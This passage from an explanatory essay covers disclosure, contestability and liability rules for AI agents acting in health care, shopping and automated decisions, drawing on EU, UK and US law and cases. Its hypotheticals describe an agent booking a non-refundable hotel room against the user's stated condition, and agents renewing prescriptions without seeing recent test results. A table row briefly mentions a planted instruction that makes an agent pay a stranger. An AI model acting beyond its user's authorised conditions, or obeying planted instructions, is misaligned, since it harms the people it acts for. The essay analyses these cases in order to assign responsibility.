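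In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act focuses on direct contact between a person and an AI. Article 7 of Italy's Law 132/2025 goes further and requires that patients be told whenever AI is used in their care, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* explains.

| Use of AI | California | EU AI Act, Article 50 | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes and sends a clinical message | Notice | Notice | Notice |
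| AI drafts it, and a clinician reviews and sends it | No notice | Probably no notice | Notice |
| AI helps choose a treatment but has no contact with the patient | Not covered by AB 3030 | No notice | Notice |

AB 3030 regulates messages, so it can leave the more important use of AI undisclosed. Suppose an agent renews a patient's prescription without review, and a receptionist phones to say the tablets are ready. AB 3030 requires no notice because AI didn't write the message, even though AI made the decision. The law would require a notice if the doctor had made the decision and AI had written an unreviewed text message about it.

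### Whether review should replace disclosure

The case for California's exemption is that a doctor who reads a message before sending it takes responsibility for every word, as with a letter that a secretary drafted. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to review messages. Physicians in the focus groups worried that more notices would overwhelm patients and add to paperwork.

AB 3030 doesn't define how careful a review must be, and doctors often accept wrong AI suggestions. A clinic could avoid telling patients about the AI by having someone click through 200 messages in a morning. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* argues that patients who know about the AI are better placed to ask questions, seek a second opinion and report errors. That is a reason to tell them even when someone has reviewed the message, since a busy reviewer may miss errors.

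Many patients want to know when AI is used in their care. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 participants (66.7%) rated it important to be told about every use. The study was small, and some focus group participants didn't mind missing notices about AI used for scheduling.

It seems best to let review replace disclosure when AI only helped with the wording. If AI materially influenced a diagnosis or treatment, the patient should know, even after a review. The notice should also include information the patient can use. In the prescription case, this notice might have prevented the harm: "An AI system renewed these tablets without seeing any blood tests after 1 November. Call us if you've had one since."

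If a parent's own assistant shortens the clinic's message to "Prescription ready", the parent never sees the notice it contained. Assistants that summarise medical messages should keep such notices intact.

### Overstretched families and patients without a doctor

Many families don't have the attentive parent and unhurried doctor that the strict view compares an agent with. Cooper (2026), in *Can AI Free Women from the Mental Load of Caregiving?*, cites research linking a disproportionate share of planning and worrying for the family to depression, stress and burnout in mothers. A tired parent may sign the school form without reading it, or miss the deadline and the child misses the trip. An agent that searches every email might find the penicillin letter that the parent forgot.

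This is a strong argument for letting agents do clerical work but a weaker one for letting them consent, because most of the work is finding the form, the dates and the medical details. Once an agent has found these, the parent might need two minutes to check the allergies and make the decisions. An agent could also translate the form for a parent who would otherwise have signed it without understanding it.

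The relief may also be smaller than the companies hope. Two thirds of the parents in the Lurie Children's survey said AI had reduced their mental load, but the average reported saving was 58 minutes a week. Cooper points to the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who found that washing machines and vacuum cleaners increased women's work by raising standards of cleanliness. Schools could similarly add to parents' work by sending more forms once agents make them easy to complete.

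The argument is stronger for patients without a doctor. In *Exploring the Acceptance and Opportunities of Using a Specific Generative AI Chatbot*, parents of children with chronic rheumatic conditions said they would probably turn to a chatbot when health professionals weren't available. Many adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and they may run out of tablets if an agent doesn't renew their prescriptions.

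In that situation there is no doctor whose judgement the agent would replace. The patient can also be the user, able to choose the agent, answer its questions and stop it. This removes much of the objection to two-step delegation, although the agent still has to be accurate enough for the drug in question. A parent would still need to consent for a child, and a clinician would still need to handle any case outside the agent's limits. A health service that uses agents to reach these patients should therefore keep enough clinicians to take the cases the agents pass on.

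## Challenging what an agent did and getting it put right

A clinic's agent will sometimes renew the wrong prescription without passing the case to a clinician. The patient then needs contestability, a practical way to get the decision reviewed by someone with the power to change it.

Challenging an agent's action and getting it put right is different from explanation, override and compensation. A patient who learns that an agent renewed a prescription based on an old kidney test has an explanation, but the renewal still stands. A doctor who cancels the renewal has overridden the agent, perhaps without hearing from the patient. If the clinic later pays for the harm, it has compensated the patient, but the agent may renew the same tablets next month unless someone corrects the record.

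### What a challenge needs

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a loan applicant rejected for "insufficient credit history". The applicant knows the reason but can't check whether the lender had the right data, test whether a change would alter the result, or compare the decision with other people's. Schillemans, whom Cranefield and Oren cite, divides accountability into giving information, debating it and reaching a judgement, and an explanation covers only the first of these.

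Stewart lists five points at which a challenge can fail. The table applies them to the invented case of an agent that bought an insurance policy without flood cover.

| What is missing | How the challenge fails |
|---|---|
| A reason | The household learns only that it has a new policy |
| Evidence | The provider calls the policy "the best match" but won't release the action record |
| Somewhere to complain | The household has the record, but the provider has no appeal process |
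| A standard | The provider's staff can reject a complaint for any reason |
| A remedy | The provider admits the mistake and leaves the household without flood cover |

Stewart argues that research and regulation have concentrated on the first problem and neglected the second. To test how much evidence matters, Stewart collected 168 legal cases about automated decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which courts and regulators had resolved 120. People who had at least some evidence about how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, compared with one of 11 for people who had none.

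These figures can't show that access to evidence helps people win cases. Lawyers choose which cases to bring, and Stewart expects this selection to explain much of the gap. The coding probably widens the gap too. Stewart coded every case alone and counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so the measure of access partly reflects how strong the claim was.

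Evidence also isn't enough without a legal claim. In six cases against online platforms, people had full access to evidence about the algorithm and still lost, because Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

Stewart proposes a right to rerun a decision with different inputs to see whether the result changes, which doesn't require seeing inside the model. A test like this helped expose iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software rejected older applicants. One person applied twice, changing only the date of birth, and got an interview only with the more recent date. The company paid $365,000 to settle a case brought by the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

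This right would suit AI agents well, but an agent can give different answers to the same request, so one rerun proves little and a fair test might need dozens. People could also use reruns to cheat, for instance by learning what to say to get a prescription. Stewart would therefore have licensed representatives run the tests in high-risk areas.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, alongside audits and other rules for whole systems. They compare existing ways of challenging private companies' decisions. These differ in whether the law fixes the steps in advance and whether it sets a test for who should win.

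| | Law fixes the steps in advance | Law sets a general standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedure only** | US system for disputing the removal of online content over copyright | EU right to contest automated decisions |
| **Procedure and a test for who wins** | US rules for disputing credit card bills | EU "right to be forgotten" by search engines |

The credit card model seems best for purchases by agents. Most of these disputes are small and similar, and a customer who is owed $30 needs a deadline and a clear test more than a careful hearing. Medical decisions vary too much for fixed steps to be enough on their own.

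### Three kinds of dispute

A user may have a dispute with the provider of their own agent, as the household without flood cover does. The user has a contract with the provider and can describe what they asked for, but the provider wrote the contract and usually holds the action record.

An affected person may have a dispute with the agent's user. The patient in the prescription case can complain to the doctor, who can correct the renewal the same day. The gym member who lost a waiting-list place to a stranger's agent was worse off, because they had no contract with that agent's provider and may not have known whom to ask. A child is in an even harder position if the parent who would normally complain for them is the one whose agent made the mistake. Services that accept requests from agents should therefore let affected people report errors directly to the service, and should correct those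 errors without waiting for the agent's user to agree.

A person may also dispute a decision that an institution used an agent to make about them, such as an insurer's refusal of a claim. Most law on automated decisions deals with this situation. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which discusses government decisions, adds that one person's challenge can uncover an error that affects many others.

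### European law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for health data.

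Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, organisations can try to avoid it by adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone after SCHUFA scored them, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

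In 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. In the case before it, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Giving the customer a complex formula would not be enough, but showing how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the information to the regulator or court, which decides what the person may see.

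"Actually applied" is a hard standard to meet for an AI agent, because the reasons a model gives for an action may not be what caused it. An organisation that reruns the decision with one fact changed is better placed to comply than one that asks the model for its reasons.

The European Commission has proposed making Article 22 more permissive. The campaign group EDRi (2026) describes the current article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft by the member states dropped the proposed change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The privacy group noyb has analysed over 1,000 amendments by members of the European Parliament for its *Ranking* of who supports privacy. Article 22 stays as it is until Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

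The UK has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed most of the protection against automated decisions, so organisations can make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most lawful grounds. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records. People's rights after a decision are much the same as before. Organisations have to tell them about the decision, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result.

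The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, expects agents to make many more decisions of this kind. According to Chan's *When AI Acts* (2026), it is developing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The ICO also warns that it can be hard to tell which company is responsible when one supplies the model, another the tools and a third the data. A person with a complaint shouldn't have to work this out. It would be fairer for the company they dealt with to accept the complaint and recover its costs from its suppliers.

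Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even if a human made the final decision. It does not give the person a right to have the decision reconsidered.

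Article 86 also has large gaps. It covers only the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes pricing life and health insurance but not home insurance. If the doctor's renewal agent is high-risk because it is a medical device, it falls under a separate part of the Act, so Article 86 doesn't apply.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because it isn't among the exceptions in the amended timetable that Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces. But the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains, so an organisation could argue that it has no high-risk system yet. A person refused a loan in December 2026 would therefore do better to rely on the GDPR. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 will face the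 high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them later.

### California and Colorado

From January 2027, California's rules on automated decisions apply to businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. These businesses must let people opt out unless they offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The consumer column *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* criticizes this use of human review as a loophole for companies.

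The complaint is fair, because the company makes the choice. But many people would be better off with the appeal, because it helps those who discover the problem after the decision, whereas opting out requires them to worry about it beforehand. The column also points out that laws like this don't cover other serious losses, such as money taken from a hacked account.

Colorado has been reworking its 2024 AI law. The original version provided for a statement of reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. In September 2026 the state was still consulting on what it means for software to "materially influence" a decision. Under one option, a factor would count unless its effect was trivial, even if other factors mattered more.

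That would close the loophole of adding a human who always agrees, but it would also cover more routine software. The lenders' trade group AFSA (2026) prefers the other option. It estimates that complying for one activity with ten to fifteen covered decisions a year would take months and cost over $200,000. That is at least $13,000 per decision in the first year. AFSA has an interest in a high estimate, and a lender with so few decisions could have a person make them. Still, the figure is a reason to simplify the procedure for small numbers of decisions.

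| Law | What triggers it | What a person can demand | Does it cover an agent the person chose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects | Human intervention, a hearing for their view and a challenge | Unclear |
| UK rules | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a challenge | Unclear |
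| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation's decision based on a listed high-risk system | An explanation | Not when someone uses an agent for private purposes |
| California | A business replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision | An opt-out, or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision | Probably not |
| Colorado | Software materially influences a consequential decision | Reasons, correction and an appeal (2024 version) | Probably not |

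These laws mostly cover decisions that an organisation makes about a person, whereas a personal agent makes decisions on that person's behalf. The household in the insurance case could try to invoke Article 22 against the agent's provider, since the provider's software processed their data and signed them up to a contract. The provider would reply that the household made the decision by asking for the switch. Courts haven't settled this. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, so a child couldn't use it against a parent whose agent filled in a form.

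Users therefore have to rely mainly on contract and consumer law. In the United States, the proposed AI AGENT Act would add to these.

### Who is liable

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's mistake. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Moffatt kept a screenshot of this answer. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

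Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

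The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case was also easy in some respects, since the chatbot belonged to the airline and only gave information. But the decision's main point is that a company is responsible for the mistakes of software it puts in front of customers, and that probably applies to agents that act as well.

Chan explains that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority holds businesses responsible for their AI agents even if another company designed them. Breaking consumer law can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and it may also have to compensate customers.

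In a later American case, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies software that employers use to screen job applicants. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's tools and was rejected every time. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed him to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants. In 2025 the court let applicants over 40 pursue claims of age discrimination together. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated. If Mobley's argument succeeds, people harmed by an institution's AI agent may be able to sue the company that supplied it, which would matter most when the institution is small or has closed.

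It's less clear when users can get compensation from the provider of their own agent. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Providers will have to pay for injuries, property damage and the loss of personal data that a defective product causes, even if they weren't careless. In complex cases, courts can order the provider to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective.

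A family whose agent permanently deleted their photographs could have a good claim under these rules, and so could a patient harmed by a faulty renewal agent. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of a bad insurance policy, so it excludes most mistakes a shopping agent makes.

### A disputed hotel booking

Suppose a customer in the United States asks an agent to book "a refundable hotel room in Chicago for 12 March, up to $200". The agent uses a saved credit card to book a $180 room for that night, but the rate is non-refundable. The customer's meeting then moves to April, and the hotel refuses to return the money.

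The customer authorised a booking on that date and at that price, but only for a refundable room, so the agent overreached by booking a non-refundable one. The action record shows that the hotel's page displayed "non-refundable" a minute before the agent paid. The software around the model had checked the price but not the cancellation terms.

The hotel has done nothing wrong. It described the room correctly, and it can rely on the agent's apparent authority. It might offer a credit out of goodwill, but it probably doesn't have to.

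Next, the customer could dispute the charge with the bank that issued the card. According to AllMind AI's summary of the rules, customers generally have 60 days from the statement date to do this, and the bank must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles. But US law defines unauthorised use as use by a person, other than the cardholder, who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. The bank would probably conclude that this wasn't fraud, because an AI agent isn't a person in law, the customer gave it the card, and the booking is in the customer's name.

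The customer also can't win by claiming that the hotel didn't deliver what it had agreed to, because the hotel is ready to provide exactly the room that the agent booked. The underlying problem, described in the trade publication The Green Sheet, is that dispute rules are based on the assumption that a human decided to buy.

That leaves the provider, and the claim against it should be strong. The customer stated a condition, the agent had read a page showing that the room didn't meet it, and the agent paid anyway. Even if no refundable room was available under $200, as the provider might argue, the agent should have reported that instead of paying, and the customer would still have the $180.

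A small change in the record can shift the loss to someone else.

| What the record shows | Who should bear the loss |
|---|---|
| The page displayed "non-refundable", and the agent booked without asking | The agent's provider |
| The page displayed "free cancellation", but the hotel refuses a refund | The hotel, through a card dispute if necessary |
| The customer never mentioned refunds | The customer |
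| The customer approved a summary that clearly showed "non-refundable" | The customer |
| A planted instruction made the agent pay a stranger | The bank or the stranger's payment company at first, then possibly the provider |

The customer's approval should count only if the important term was easy to see. If the summary put "non-refundable" in small print under a large green button, the provider should bear at least part of the loss.

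Visa and Mastercard have introduced payment tokens for agents. A token replaces the card number and can tie a payment to one agent and to limits that the customer set. This helps against thieves and against an agent that overspends. It would not have stopped this booking, which was at a real hotel and cost under $200, unless someone had also recorded "refundable" as a condition that software could check. A signed purchase mandate might include such a condition.

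Better records can also hurt the customer, because a token proving that they gave the agent permission to pay makes it harder to claim fraud. Card networks that collect this evidence should therefore add a separate type of dispute for cases where an agent broke its user's recorded conditions, and charge the cost to the agent's provider. For small sums, the provider would often save money by refunding at once, since an hour of staff time spent investigating could easily cost more than the $31 that Operator spent on eggs.

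Consumers can also cancel some purchases during a cooling-off period. In the UK and the EU, this lasts 14 days for most goods bought online, but hotel rooms booked for fixed dates are exempt. In Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI raises transparency questions for retailers*, the lawyer Malcolm Dowden argues that a retailer can't meet its duty to inform a consumer by telling only the consumer's agent. If a court agreed, a shop that told only the agent about the right to cancel might not have informed the customer, and in the UK that failure can extend the cancellation period by up to a year.

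### Whether a human must hear the appeal

EU, UK and Californian rules all give a human a role in appeals. A person can consider a fact that the system has no field for, for example, that a patient stopped taking the tablets because they caused dizziness. A person can also recognise that the rule itself is unfair, while an agent that applies a faulty rule perfectly will reject every appeal against it.

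There is also a moral argument for having a person reply. Someone who has lost a job or access to a treatment may reasonably want a reply from a person who can be asked to justify it and held responsible for it. This argument is strong for consequential decisions, but few people would care whether a person or an agent refunds a duplicate charge.

Human review alone may not be enough. Automation bias can affect appeal reviewers too, and a reviewer who sees only the agent's file can't notice what is missing from it. An automated check that searched the patient's full record could find last week's kidney result in seconds.

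An organisation should also compare how often its reviewers and its software get appeals right, using cases where it later learns the correct decision. If its reviewers change none of 1,000 decisions and an audit finds that 50 were wrong, the human appeal is only a formality.

A sensible compromise is to let software grant an appeal but not refuse one. Suppose a company receives 1,000 appeals a month, and each takes a person 15 minutes to review. If software can confirm from documents that 600 of the people appealing are right, it can correct those decisions immediately. Staff then spend 100 hours on the other 400 appeals instead of 250 hours on all 1,000, and a person still considers every appeal before it is refused.

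Letting software grant appeals works only when granting them is safe. A mistaken refund costs the company money, but a mistaken decision to issue a blood thinner could kill someone, so a clinician should decide whether to grant or deny that appeal. The software that checks appeals should be different from the agent that made the decision, or it may repeat the same mistake. Because people will look for ways to fool the software, staff should check a sample of the appeals it grants.

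### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the technology and its maker are protected at the expense of the nearest human.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to identify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

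Vasquez did bear some responsibility. Her job was to watch the road, and investigators found that a television programme had been streaming on her phone. But Uber had given one person a monotonous task that people are known to do badly, and relied on her to catch whatever its software missed.

Agents can leave doctors, parents and office workers responsible for actions they had little or no chance to check. A doctor with 200 renewals to approve before lunch may be the only person whose name is on a harmful prescription. If a provider's terms make users responsible for everything their agent does, a parent could have to answer for a form they never saw.

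An agent's mistake doesn't excuse everyone involved. A doctor who had ten minutes to review a prescription renewal, a clear warning about the kidney result and the power to refuse should answer for approving it. If the doctor didn't have these, whoever designed the process or set the workload is mainly to blame.

A right to human review can create a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they have little control over. A company might give one employee hundreds of appeals a day, then point out that a human considered each one. Courts and regulators can check for this if the company has to record how long each review took, what the reviewer saw and how often reviewers changed the result.

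### When agents file the appeals

Appeal systems depend on most people not appealing. Suppose a successful appeal is worth £50, and preparing one takes an hour that the person values at £15. Appealing is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 30%. If an agent can prepare the appeal for 10 pence, that threshold falls to 0.2%. An institution could then face many times more appeals, most of them weak, and people with strong cases would wait longer.

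Americans disputed 158 million card transactions in 2025, 29% more than in 2021, according to Bloomberg Businessweek figures cited in Boing Boing's *Bloomberg calls chargebacks "friendly fraud"*. Bloomberg describes shoppers who dispute charges they know are legitimate, while Boing Boing adds in its headline that a dispute is often the only option. The figures don't show how many disputes were honest, or that agents caused the increase, but agents could make both honest and dishonest ones easier to file.

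Not all of the extra appeals would be a problem. In the example above, someone with a 25% chance of being owed £50 now gives up, and so do people with much better cases who can't spare the hour or don't know how to write a complaint. If a company stays within its appeals budget only because these people don't complain, it is saving money by leaving errors uncorrected.

Allowing one appeal per decision, and a second only with new evidence, would be better than charging a fee for each appeal. A fee would deter weak cases, but also people with little money. The institution could also require an agent to show whom it represents and that this person approved the appeal. This would stop a company from filing thousands of complaints for people who don't know about them.

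Many appeals will raise the same question, for example when one faulty update affects thousands of insurance policies. The provider should then answer it once and correct every affected policy. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes a right for groups to contest an AI system together. This would help when an agent repeats an error across many people, because a group can afford an expert and show a pattern that no single member could see. People would still need their own appeals when the facts differ, as with a patient whose kidney result is in a file that the agent didn't open.
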